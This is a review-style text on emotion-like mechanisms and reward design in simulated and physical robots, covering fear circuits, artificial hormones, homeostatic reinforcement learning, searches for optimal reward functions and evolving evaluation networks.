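This argument describes a function that emotion could serve but doesn't prove that nothing else could serve it. In a game simple enough to solve, a player can calculate the best move and doesn't need fear. For example, Nakahara and Toda (1964), in *Optimal Strategies and Human Behavior in Fungus-Eater Game 4*, derived the best strategy for one of a series of games based on the robot. The case for emotion therefore depends on worlds that are too complicated or change too fast for such calculation.

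Pfeifer (1994) took up the idea with autonomous robots he called "New Fungus Eaters". He thought the subject needed a radically different approach because many years of research on human emotion had produced almost no consensus.

### Function, expression and feeling

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "emotion", which can refer to a mechanism that controls behaviour, a display that others can read, or a feeling. In *Emotions* (2004), Arbib and Fellous distinguish emotion as control, which affects what an agent does, attends to and learns, from emotion as expression, which serves communication and social coordination. The robot Kismet, for example, conveys an emotional state through its face, gaze and voice, and it could do so whether or not that state affected anything else it did. Arbib and Fellous leave feelings aside because there is "no criterion" for saying that a robot has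 them.

The experiments below concern how robots control their behaviour. If a robot survives longer with an emotion mechanism than without one, the mechanism is useful, but the difference in lifespan cannot establish that the robot feels anything. Parisi (2011), in *The other half of the embodied mind*, calls his robots' emotions "felt", but by this he means that they play an identifiable role in behaviour. That definition makes the claim easy to test but does not address whether the robots feel anything in the ordinary sense.

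The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs holds that a robot would need an internal constitution similar to a human's in the relevant respects before anyone could correctly attribute emotions and feelings to it. Cañamero (2019) quotes this view in *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research* and sees a risk of circularity in any such criteria, because a theorist could define emotion by certain features, apply the word to whatever has them, and exclude everything else without learning anything.

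Studies of emotional expression need a different design that includes an audience. *Emotions in Relation* (Damiano and Dumouchel, 2020) proposes replacing the question "Can robots have emotions?" with whether robots can coordinate emotionally with people. Experimenters can test this for each robot, but the result describes the robot and the person together. It reveals little about what the robot would choose alone, which is what matters for a theory of how its values formed.

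### Fear in a simulated robot

Parisi's theory divides behaviour into two levels. At the strategic level, an animal decides which motivation to pursue, based on which is strongest at that moment. At the tactical level, it carries out the behaviour that satisfies that motivation. An animal may be good at finding both food and water but slow to switch when thirst becomes more urgent than hunger. In this theory, emotions work at the strategic level by quickly strengthening one motivation, so that the animal makes the right choice in time.

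Parisi and Petrosino tested the theory in 2010 with simulated Kheperas, small round research robots with two wheels. Each robot's environment contained food and, from time to time, a predator. The robot died if it didn't eat or if the predator caught it. It could sense only a limited distance ahead. In its neural network, input units encoded the presence and location of food and predator, and connected through a layer of internal units to the output units that drove the wheels. A genetic algorithm evolved the connection strengths over successive generations.

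A second population evolved under the same conditions, but its networks also had an "emotional circuit". The circuit's units received signals only from the predator sensors and sent signals either to the internal units or straight to the motor units. Unlike the other internal units, they had no bias and so were not active by default, they responded only above a threshold, and they could stay active for several cycles after the signal that had triggered them. The threshold and the persistence evolved along with the connection strengths.

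The robots with the circuit lived longer. When the predator appeared, they immediately stopped looking for food and fled, and they kept running after they had lost sight of it. Robots without the circuit switched more slowly, and the predator killed more of them. Parisi reports the same kind of advantage for robots that had to choose between eating and one other activity: drinking, mating, caring for offspring, or resting while an injury healed. He gives no survival times, so his account doesn't show how much longer the robots with the circuit lived.

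### Emotion or memory?

The circuit gave the robots a memory as well as an alarm, and any kind of memory would have helped in this environment. A robot only sees what is in front of it, so it loses sight of the predator when it turns to flee. The ordinary network has no units that stay active, so it then keeps no trace of the predator, and the next piece of food attracts the robot as usual. A unit that stays active for a few cycles corrects this, whether or not it is called emotional.

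Memory can't explain the whole result, because the robots with the circuit also reacted faster when the predator first came into view. The direct connection from the predator sensors to the motors or the larger number of units might explain the faster reaction. Three more populations would help separate these explanations.

| Added to the ordinary network | If these robots live as long as those with the full circuit |
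|---|---|
| The emotional circuit without persistence | A fast alarm is enough, and memory adds nothing |
| The same number of persistent units, receiving signals from every sensor | A general memory is enough, and a circuit reserved for danger adds nothing |
| Ordinary units, with as many evolvable numbers as the circuit has | A larger network is enough |

If all three fell short, the advantage would depend on combining memory with a dedicated alarm, which is closer to what Parisi means by emotion. Parisi writes that the results still need to be compared with those of alternative models.

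It is also unclear whether the circuit changed the robot's motivations or simply triggered an escape. The robots in the predator experiment had no hunger sensor, so they could not weigh hunger against danger. Several of the later robots did have one, and researchers could test the question by showing the predator to such robots at different energy levels. If the circuit strengthens one motive among several, a starving robot should sometimes stay for a meal that a well-fed robot would abandon. If the circuit is a reflex, both should flee alike.

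The comparison was also a weak test of the theory. Evolution could have set the circuit's connections near zero, making the larger network behave like the smaller one, so the extra units could hardly hurt performance except by giving evolution more numbers to tune. The experiment is still good evidence that a few persistent units tied to danger are enough to improve a choice between two motives.

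### Robots with artificial hormones

Lola Cañamero's group at the University of Hertfordshire built a similar mechanism into physical robots. Avila-García and Cañamero (2005), in *Hormonal Modulation of Perception in Motivation-Based Action Selection Architectures*, describe Lego robots in a walled arena one metre square. Bright patches on the floor stood for heat and dark patches for food. Each robot had a temperature and an energy level, and it died if its deficit in either reached 100. Searching added 0.2 to both deficits at each 260-millisecond step of the program. Feeding reduced the energy deficit by 1 per step and raised the temperature deficit by 0.3, while warming up reduced the temperature deficit and raised the energy deficit by the same amounts.

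A single robot managed well, but when two robots shared the arena, one could block a patch that the other needed or push the other off it. The robots also stopped for nearby resources when they had a more urgent need, which the researchers call over-opportunism. For example, a robot with a temperature deficit of 80 and an energy deficit of 20 might come across food. If it ignores the food, it has 100 steps, or 26 seconds, to find heat before it freezes. If it stops to eat its fill, it feeds for 20 steps and its temperature deficit rises to 86, which leaves only 70 steps for the search.

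Avila-García and Cañamero corrected both problems with one number, which they called a hormone. The hormone's concentration was the robot's risk of death plus how strongly it detected its competitor. As the hormone rose, the robot gave less weight to the food and heat in front of it, so its internal deficits had more influence on its choices. The hormone also affected the bumpers. When facing its competitor, a robot at little risk of death stopped registering contact and pushed, while a robot at greater risk still registered contact and backed away.

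Over 16 runs of about five minutes each, the robots with the hormone regained a stable cycle of feeding and warming. When the competitor approached, they also stopped feeding and drove straight towards it, then either shoved it or retreated. The researchers say an observer could read this as aggression, fear or the protection of resources. Those words describe the robots' movements, as they do with Braitenberg's vehicles. The builders had chosen the hormone levels at which pushing would start and stop, so the switch between attack and retreat was expected.

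The mechanism could also misfire. In one version Cañamero describes, the robots could not tell a competitor from a wall, so a robot stuck in a corner might keep ramming the wall until it "died". She compares this to misdirected anger in animals.

In a second experiment, one robot became a predator that chased the other and damaged it by touching a wire ring around its body. The prey could repair itself in a nest in one corner. Without a hormone, it responded too little to the threat of damage, because its only predator sensor pointed forwards and the predator seldom passed in front. The researchers added a hormone that rose at each sighting, to a maximum of 100, and kept 98 per cent of its level from one step to the next. Each unit of hormone added 0.005 to the damage that the prey perceived, on a scale from 0 to 1.

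The hormone works as a memory. At full concentration, an undamaged robot perceives damage of 0.5. The concentration halves about every 34 steps, or nine seconds (0.98<sup>34</sup> ≈ 0.5), so nine seconds after the last sighting the robot still perceives damage of 0.25. If its energy deficit is 0.2 on the same scale, and it acts only on its largest deficit, it will still be heading for the nest.

The researchers ran each design for almost two hours. With the hormone, the prey spent significantly more time looking for the nest and recovering in it, and it broke off feeding and warming up more often. It also stayed viable more reliably. The mechanism should produce this result, and the confusion between emotion and memory is the same as in Parisi and Petrosino's experiment. Here, though, the builders say openly that they used the hormone to preserve a signal that the sensor had lost.

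### Pleasure as a control condition

A later study from Cañamero's group had better controls. Nao, a small humanoid robot, had to alternate between two kinds of coloured ball that stood for food and water. A "pleasure" hormone made the balls more attractive to it. In one condition the hormone rose when the robot satisfied a need, and in others the experimenters held it constant. They also tried adding an extra dose each time the robot ate or drank, regardless of need, and varied how plentiful and accessible the food and water were.

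Pleasure is commonly thought to be useful because it signals that something has met a need, but it can also help a robot in other ways. Cañamero reports that the hormone that tracked needs did not do best in every environment. In some easy environments, the robot stayed most viable when its pleasure was as high as possible, while in others a constant, moderate level worked best. A constant level carries no information about needs, so its benefit must have come from something else, such as making the robot readier to approach resources in general.

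This experiment tested a theory of value in a way the theory could have failed, at least for this robot. It also shows why researchers need to compare an emotion mechanism with a steady push in the same direction, as well as with nothing at all. If the group had compared the changing hormone only with no hormone, any improvement would have looked like evidence that pleasure acts as a signal.

Cañamero also acknowledges that, because she chose a function for each basic emotion in her early simulations, the model could not show how emotions arise as side effects of other processes, or how little machinery they need. Pacella, Ponticorvo and colleagues (2017), in *Basic emotions and adaptation*, observe that many studies have simulated emotional responses but few have analysed how such behaviour could evolve from the problems an environment poses. Herrera and Moffat made one attempt, with robots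 that evolved apparently emotional reactions to danger in a predator and prey scenario.

### A need for company

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner extended the list of needs beyond bodily ones. His PSI theory describes how people form and pursue intentions, and much of it runs as a computer program. An agent called James lived on a simulated island and had to look after its own needs. Dörner's group reported that it behaved much as people did in the same environment. The group then planned to put several agents together and give them a need for affiliation, defined as a need to receive "signals of legitimacy" at intervals. Too few signals would put an agent in deficit, much as too little water would.

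In *Group cohesion in multi-agent scenarios as an emergent behavior*, Volkmer and Alsabah (2022) simulated PSI agents that needed group affiliation, certainty and competence (confidence in their own abilities). The agents came to help members of their own group and act as adversaries towards outsiders. Volkmer and Alsabah call this behaviour emergent and the help altruistic. In biology, help is altruistic only if it reduces the helper's fitness, and an agent's needs do not measure fitness.

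The simulated agents need to belong to a group, which gives them a reason to treat its members well from the start, so their helping illustrates the theory more than it tests it. When Volkmer and Alsabah added a bias against outsiders, the agents became aggressive towards the other group, as expected, but their own group also became more cohesive. The second effect is less obvious because the bias did not include any loyalty to insiders. The next step would be to remove the needs one at a time to find out whether the extra cohesion depends on affiliation or on the other two needs.

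### Reward as the fall in a drive

Most of these robots turned needs into action through a fixed rule or an evolved network. Animals also learn which actions serve their needs. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) connects needs with learning through a formula for reward. Keramati and Gutkin argue that theories of learning assume an animal maximises reward without explaining how the brain constructs it, while theories of bodily regulation explain when an animal should eat but not how it learns to get food in a complicated world.

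Let hᵢ be the current level of a bodily quantity such as energy or water, and hᵢ* its set point, the level that the body works to keep. The total drive is the distance between the body's state H and the set points:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)<sup>1/m</sup>

The exponents n and m determine how gaps of different sizes combine. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the fall in drive that it causes:

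r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Setting both exponents to 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance. A robot that is 6 units short of energy and 8 short of water then has a drive of √(6² + 8²) = 10. The table shows what several outcomes are worth to this robot.

| Outcome | Remaining gaps (energy, water) | New drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat 4 units | 2, 8 | 8.25 | 1.75 |
| Drink 4 units | 6, 4 | 7.21 | 2.79 |
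| Eat 10 units | 4 too much, 8 | 8.94 | 1.06 |

Drinking is worth more than eating because the robot is thirstier than it is hungry. The large meal is worth less than the small one because it overshoots the set point. If the robot were not thirsty, the same 4 units of food would reduce its drive from 6 to 2 and earn a reward of 4, so thirst cuts the meal's value by more than half. If neither need were pressing, the food would push the robot away from its set point and earn −4. How much the robot values food changes with its needs, but the set points and the way the formula weighs them stay the same.

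Hungrier animals work harder for food, but straight-line distance doesn't capture this when there is only one need. It makes 4 units of food worth 4 both to a robot that is 10 units short and to one that is 6 short. Keramati and Gutkin therefore choose exponents with n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the gap, so the meal is worth 100 − 36 = 64 to the first robot and 36 − 4 = 32 to the second.

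### Why the future has to count for less

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its body as stable as possible, provided that it discounts the future. The proof is short if time moves in steps. Write Dₜ for the drive at step t, so that the reward for moving from one step to the next is Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. Add up all the rewards, each multiplied by one more factor of γ, and collect the terms for each drive:

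total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Because the starting drive D₀ is fixed, an agent can increase its total reward only by reducing the discounted sum of future drives, as long as γ is less than 1. Seeking reward is then the same task as keeping the body near its set points.

With γ equal to 1, the intermediate drives cancel and the total reward depends only on the first and last drives. Suppose one robot goes straight from a drive of 10 to a drive of 0, while another's drive first climbs to 20 and then falls to 0. Without discounting, both earn 10, even though the second, which loses 10 and then gains 20, may have nearly starved on the way. With γ = 0.9, the first still earns 10 and the second earns −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount future rewards.

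Keramati and Gutkin also used the theory to simulate a known experiment on anticipation. Ethanol lowers an animal's body temperature. When a cue preceded each daily injection, the drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agents could respond to the cue by raising their temperature or do nothing. Doing nothing led to a larger deviation from normal temperature and so a larger punishment. Averaged over 500 agents, the warming response became more frequent, and temperature rose above normal when the ethanol was missing.

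The match is encouraging, but the data existed before the model, and the simulation had free parameters. Keramati and Gutkin's theory also makes a riskier prediction, that animals can learn to act deliberately before a bodily disturbance, for example by pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming. According to a rival theory, predictive homeostasis, animals anticipate such disturbances only through reflexes such as shivering. If experiments showed that animals fail to learn the deliberate response, that would count against Keramati and Gutkin's theory.

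The theory also allows for values that harm the agent. An animal can't measure how food will affect its blood before digesting it, so in the model it estimates the effect from taste and other sensations in the mouth. If very palatable food makes the estimate too high, the same formula gives the animal more reward than its body's needs justify, and it overeats.

### Where do set points come from?

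The theory of homeostatic reward explains why food is worth more to a hungry agent, given that its body has a set point for energy. Keramati and Gutkin assume the set points, as Ashby did when he decided that his Homeostat's needles should stay near the centre. A designer also has to choose which quantities to include in the formula and how to weight them. If the designer measures energy in units half as large, every energy gap doubles, and the robot will rank food above water more often even though its body hasn't changed. The theory therefore explains many temporary preferences in terms of a few lasting ones, but not where the lasting ones come from.

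Keramati and Gutkin mention that drive can also be interpreted as the improbability of finding an organism in a given state. A fish on dry land, for example, is in an improbable state and so has a high drive. This interpretation replaces the set point with the state in which such organisms usually live, which raises the question of what made that state usual.

Pain in animals probably arose through natural selection. *The evolution of pain* (Acerbi and Parisi, 2007) modelled a small part of this process in two simulations. In the first, the body sent a pain signal when it was damaged, and the simulated organisms evolved to stop looking for food when they received it, because resting sped up healing and made them more likely to survive. In the second, the signal itself could evolve, and over the generations bodies began signalling damage to the nervous system, although the experimenters had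 not built that in.

In the second simulation, the organisms acquired a reason to rest that no designer had written into their controllers. But the experimenters had still decided that damage would shorten life and that rest would heal it, and those two rules made pain useful.

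## Searching for the reward that best serves a fitness function

The pain signal in Acerbi and Parisi's simulation evolved under rules the experimenters had set. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked more generally which reward function would best serve a learning agent once someone has fixed what counts as success.

Their definition of the best reward has four parts:

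- The agent, A, is a learning program that is complete except for its reward function.
- The space of reward functions, R, contains every reward function that this agent could use.
- The distribution of environments gives the worlds the agent may find itself in and the probability of each.
- The fitness function, F, turns the history *h* of a whole lifetime into one number.

The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average fitness:

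r* = arg max<sub>r ∈ R</sub> E[F(h)]

Here *h* is the history that A produces when it learns from reward function *r*, E is the average over environments and the chance events within them, and "arg max" selects the *r* with the highest average. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. Agents with reward X end their lives with a fitness of 30 in the first world and 10 in the second, an average of 20, while agents with reward Y reach 22 in both. Reward Y is optimal, even though X does better in the first world.

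One candidate in the space, which Singh and colleagues call a fitness-based reward, rewards the agent whenever its fitness rises. Because the search includes this candidate, the optimal reward can never do worse than it. The experiments could only show whether some other reward does better, and what that reward looks like.

### Hunger and thirst

The first test world is a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner always has food and another always has water. These corners vary between agents but stay the same throughout each agent's lifetime. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating stops hunger for one step. Drinking stops thirst, which then has a 0.1 probability of returning at each later step. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness rises by one for every step without hunger, and drinking does not raise it directly.

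The agents learn by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step the agent updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max<sub>b</sub> Q(s′, b)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and *b* is any action available in *s′*. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount γ is 0.99. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally a random one.

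Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on hunger and thirst. They tried 3,240 ways of assigning rewards between −1 and 1 to the four possible combinations of the two, and each agent lived for 75,000 steps.

| State | Fitness gained | Simple fitness-based reward | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | A fixed positive number | 1.0 |
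| Neither | 1 | The same positive number | 0.5 |

They also tested a broader class of fitness-based rewards, which could use any two numbers, one for steps when the agent was hungry and the other for steps when it was not. Many reward functions beat the best of these, and all that did gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty. In the best function, a hungry agent got −0.01 when it was not thirsty and −0.05 when it was, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Fitness peaked at this penalty, and only penalties close to it helped.

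Thirst matters because a thirsty agent can eat only if it drinks, crosses the grid and reaches the food before thirst returns. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which revisited the experiment, gives the distance between the two corners as 5 to 16 steps. If every move succeeds, the agent arrives without thirst on 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 59 per cent of the shortest trips and 0.9<sup>16</sup> = 19 per cent of the longest.

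With a fitness-based reward, the agent gets no sign that drinking was useful until it next eats. Even then, Q-learning passes the credit back only one action per successful trip. The first meal raises the estimate for eating at the food, the next successful trip raises the estimate for the move before eating, and so on. If the agent walks straight across five squares each time, the credit reaches the drink on the seventh trip.

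The thirst penalty shortens this process. A drink changes the next reward from −0.05 to −0.01, so the agent can start learning to drink from its first drink. It is then more often able to eat when it comes across the food.

A large penalty causes a different problem, because it can make the trip for food not worthwhile. On the longest route, an agent that turns back whenever it becomes thirsty reaches the food on 19 per cent of trips. It then eats about 10 meals before thirst returns, which averages 1.9 meals per trip. At 0.5 per meal, these add about 0.9 to the agent's reward. The trip also involves about 9 thirsty steps, mostly on the way back. With a penalty of 0.04 these subtract about 0.4, so the trip is worthwhile. With a penalty of 0.2 they subtract 1.8, and the agent does better to stay by the water and never eat. Singh and colleagues found reward functions that kept agents free of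 thirst much more of the time but stopped them from eating often enough.

People make the same mistake when they write rewards by hand. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to design a reward for a version of this world, and 53 per cent wrote one that failed to encode the task. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that thirst is worse than hunger, but the best strategy under that reward is to drink forever.

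The negative values in the best reward also help the agent explore. Its estimates all start close to zero, so an action that brings a small negative reward soon looks worse than untried actions, and the agent tries those next. Simple fitness-based rewards are never negative, which is probably why they did very poorly. The values for the two states without hunger matter less. Oddly, they reward a fed agent more when it is thirsty than when it is not, but agents are so rarely in those states that Singh and colleagues left them out of the analysis of thirst.

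In a world with water but no food, an agent with the best reward would still learn to go and drink, because it gets a higher reward when it is only hungry than when it is also thirsty. Its fitness would be zero whatever it did. Experimenters who select only for eating can therefore end up with an agent that also avoids thirst, even when this does nothing for its fitness. The reward function captures the fact that water helps, which is true in every world. The agent still has to learn facts about its particular world, such as that the water is in the north-east corner, and these are captured by the value function.

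### Opening empty boxes

The second experiment put two boxes in corners of the same grid. Food escaped one step after the agent opened a box, so the agent had to eat immediately. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness was the number of meals. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions based on hunger and the state of the boxes, under two conditions. In the constant condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and a closed box always held food. In the step condition, agents lived for 20,000 steps and closed boxes held food only in the second half.

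*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer 2010 article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, gives the best rewards in full. "Half-open" refers to the single step in which the agent can eat.

| State | Best reward, constant condition | Best reward, step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
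| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both conditions, a hungry agent gets more reward when it opens a box than in any other hungry state, whether or not it gets a meal. In the step condition, agents with this reward spent the first 10,000 steps finding and opening empty boxes. They gained fitness at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward gained fitness slowly at first, because they still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

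The best reward also made agents run back and forth between the boxes, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. The experimenters made running the better strategy by having boxes take 10 steps on average to close, which is longer than the average trip between them.

Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction formula would give no reward for opening an empty box, since the agent stays as hungry as before. Rewarding the agent for opening boxes can still serve fitness if boxes later contain food, so selection for fitness could favour rewards that don't track a bodily need.

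### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when someone acts for a specific rewarding outcome, and intrinsic when the activity is interesting or enjoyable in itself. The term "intrinsic motivation" goes back to Harlow's 1950 report on rhesus monkeys, which worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. Hull's theory would explain such behaviour as secondary reinforcement, in which animals come to like exploring because it has led to food or safety before.

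Singh and colleagues review the evidence against that explanation. Children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with food. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new space instead of eating. A learned reward also fades unless it is regularly paired with the original one, whereas the chance to explore keeps its appeal. This suggests that evolution made exploring rewarding in itself, as it did eating.

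In their view, intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to reproductive success. Sex contributes more directly than childhood play, but both only make success more likely. The boxes experiment supports part of this view by showing that one criterion, meals eaten, can favour rewards for both eating and opening boxes, though it cannot show that play in animals arose this way.

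The reward for opening boxes is also permanent, which makes it closer to a value, in the sense of a lasting disposition, than a "shaping reward" would be. Engineers sometimes add shaping rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. These have the same effect as giving the agent different starting estimates, and the effect disappears as the agent learns. In the step condition, it might have faded before the food arrived.

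### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

An experiment in the 2010 article helps explain why an agent can achieve higher fitness by pursuing something other than fitness. The agent looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. When it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the agent can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It plans using a model of the world that it learns as it goes, but the model treats the current observation as complete information, so it keeps predicting food where the agent has found food before.

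With a fitness-based reward, agents got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. Agents that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward, which raised the average to 408.7, was

0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c),

where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. An action that it last took there ten steps ago earns 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89, about six times the reward for a meal. The reward that led to the most meals was mostly a reward for doing something different.

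Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, generalized this into an argument about designers and agents. A designer who wants worms eaten can reward the agent for eating them. That works if the agent can find the best way to get worms. If it has a poor memory, a wrong model or a short planning horizon, a different reward can compensate for the weakness.

They tested the idea by varying how many steps ahead the agent could plan. In this version of the corridor world, the agent could see the worm from anywhere. At a depth of 0 it moved at random, so no reward helped. At a depth of 8 it could plan a route to the worm from any square, and the designer's own reward was the best possible. At depths in between, a separate reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead.

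In another experiment, the agent could not tell apart two squares inside a dark room, so its model was wrong there. The best reward penalised the agent for going where its model made errors, so it learned to walk around the room. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 under the designer's reward. With its coefficients rounded, the same reward also worked well in a different world, where a strong wind made the agent's model inaccurate. This suggests a good reward can depend more on the agent's weaknesses than on the details of a particular world.

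Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward, and that the possible gain shrinks as limits are lifted. The planning experiment agrees with this for the least limited agents, but the most limited agent gained nothing either, so the gain didn't shrink steadily. Similarly, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) found in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* that alternative rewards helped only slightly in a stable world and more when the world changed or lives were short.

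The conjecture is about which reward a designer should choose for an agent. It does not predict that an agent's reward will move closer to fitness as the agent becomes more capable. An agent with a built-in penalty for thirst would keep that penalty and get better at avoiding thirst.

### How far the results reach

These experiments tested the theory that a learning agent does best when its reward is fitness itself. A well-known textbook by Sutton and Barto similarly advises engineers to use reward to specify what a robot should achieve, not how. In the worlds that Singh and colleagues built, the best rewards clearly outperformed fitness-based ones. The experimenters chose the best learning rate and amount of exploration separately for each reward function, which made the comparison fairer.

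They also decided what a reward could depend on. In the first experiment it could depend on thirst but not location. In the corridors it could depend on how recently the agent had acted, because they expected this to encourage exploration. The search found the right weights for these features, but it could not have discovered a kind of reward that nobody had included.

Each experiment kept the learning method fixed, but Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of reward functions depended heavily on the method's settings. They ranked 5,196 reward functions in a modified hungry-thirsty world, with episodes of 200 steps, then changed the discount or the learning rate and ranked them again. Agreement between the rankings was 0.04 to 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since they trained only ten agents per reward function.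 But when they retested one reward function with 1,000 agents, it did well with a discount of 0.8 and badly with 0.99.

The best reward at 0.99 was fitness-based. It gave −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every other step, with no penalty for thirst. For two newer learning algorithms, the best of 107 rewards was 1 for each step without hunger. These results support Sorg and colleagues' view that the best reward depends on the agent. They also mean that the thirst penalty of 0.04 is specific to one learning method in one world, so we can learn little from it about thirst in animals.

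Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying every candidate on a list. This shows which of those rewards would increase fitness, but not whether evolution, which has no such list, could find them. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) partly filled this gap with genetic programming, which breeds small programs by selection and random variation. In the hungry-thirsty world, it produced better rewards than the exhaustive search had, because it wasn't restricted to a fixed set of numbers. Adding irrelevant inputs slowed the genetic search only a little.

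Selection can therefore find such rewards, at least when a computer scores every candidate across many worlds and keeps the best. In 1991, Ackley and Littman had already tried the harder case of a population whose members live, breed and die in a shared world, without this scoring.

### Intrinsic motivation in 2026

Researchers still use the framework, though seldom with exhaustive search. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) adjusted an agent's reward during its lifetime, step by step in the direction that improved results. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) defines the problem in almost the same terms as the 2009 paper, as finding the reward that gives the trained agent the highest score on a separate fitness function.

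Other researchers look for one intrinsic reward that works everywhere, instead of searching for the one that best serves a given fitness function. Belikov (2026) reviews the main candidates and how they fail in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent with a reward for surprise may keep watching random noise because it can never learn to predict it. A reward for learning progress avoids this, because the agent's predictions of noise don't improve.

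"Empowerment" rewards an agent for being able to produce many different outcomes. Four moves that lead to four different squares are worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A switch that the agent can set directly to any of 16 positions is worth 4 bits, so the agent may never leave it. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and doubts that a better reward alone can prevent it.

As a remedy, Belikov proposes giving agents a limited supply of energy, much as Toda did with his Fungus-Eater. Each action would use some energy. An agent running low would move less reliably and so have less control. An agent rewarded only for control would then have a reason to leave its toy and eat, even though food itself earned no reward. Belikov plans to test this by removing the effect of energy on movement. If the agents still chased prey, they would be doing it for some other reason. The article reports no results from these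 experiments.

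## Populations whose rewards evolve

In 1991, the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a population in which each creature inherited a way of judging its situation and used those judgements to learn how to act.

The review *Learning and evolution* explains why this arrangement might be useful. An animal's senses deliver a huge amount of information, but only a little of it indicates how well the animal is doing or how it should change its behaviour, and it does so very indirectly. Evolution may be able to turn some of that information into a reward signal that the animal generates for itself.

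### Inherited judgements and learned actions

Ackley and Littman's creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls and carnivores. The original article gave no learning rates and few other settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) had to choose their own when they rebuilt the world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, each move uses 0.3 units of energy, a plant restores up to 100, and a carnivore's attack removes a tenth of an agent's full health. An agent dies when its energy or health reaches zero, and can reproduce if it has enough energy.

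Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the agent senses into a single number for how good the situation is. Its weights are inherited and never change during the agent's life. The action network turns the same inputs into a move. An agent inherits the starting weights of this network too, but adjusts them by learning. Its reward for a move is the resulting change in its own evaluation:

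r = E(after) − E(before)

If *r* is positive, the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar situations, and if *r* is negative, less likely.

Suppose an agent steps towards a plant, and its signal for "plant ahead" rises from 0.67 to 0.83. If the evaluation network gives that signal a weight of +0.6, the evaluation rises by about 0.1 and the agent learns to approach plants. With a weight of −0.6, the evaluation falls by the same amount and the agent learns to walk away from food, even while it starves. It can't discover the mistake because the evaluation network is its only standard. Keramati and Gutkin's reward is also a change in an internal measure, but the designers chose their agents' set points, whereas the agents here inherit a measure that can be wrong.

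Lecture notes on genetic algorithms, *Chapter 3*, give the number of weights as 84, each coded by four bits, which allows 2<sup>336</sup>, or about 10<sup>101</sup>, different genomes. In the rebuilt version, 28 inputs feed one evaluation output and two action outputs. This also makes 84 connections, 28 for judging a situation and 56 for acting.

### Learning, evolution and both

Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could only learn, could only evolve, kept fixed random weights, or moved at random. They measured how long each population took to die out. Those that could do both lasted longest, and those that could only learn outlasted those that could only evolve.

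*Chapter 3* concludes that learning mattered more than evolution in this world, and that it is easier to specify what is good than what to do. The agents' inputs make the second conclusion plausible. Each agent senses plants separately to the north, south, east and west. A good evaluation network can give all four signals the same positive weight, while a good action network needs a different response to each.

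Ackley and Littman reported no measure of variation and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each strategy 4,000 times, stopping any population still alive after 2,000 steps.

| What the agents could do | Mean survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learn and evolve | 1,075 |
| Learn only | 1,015 |
| Keep fixed random weights | 905 |
| Move at random | 864 |
| Evolve only | 837 |

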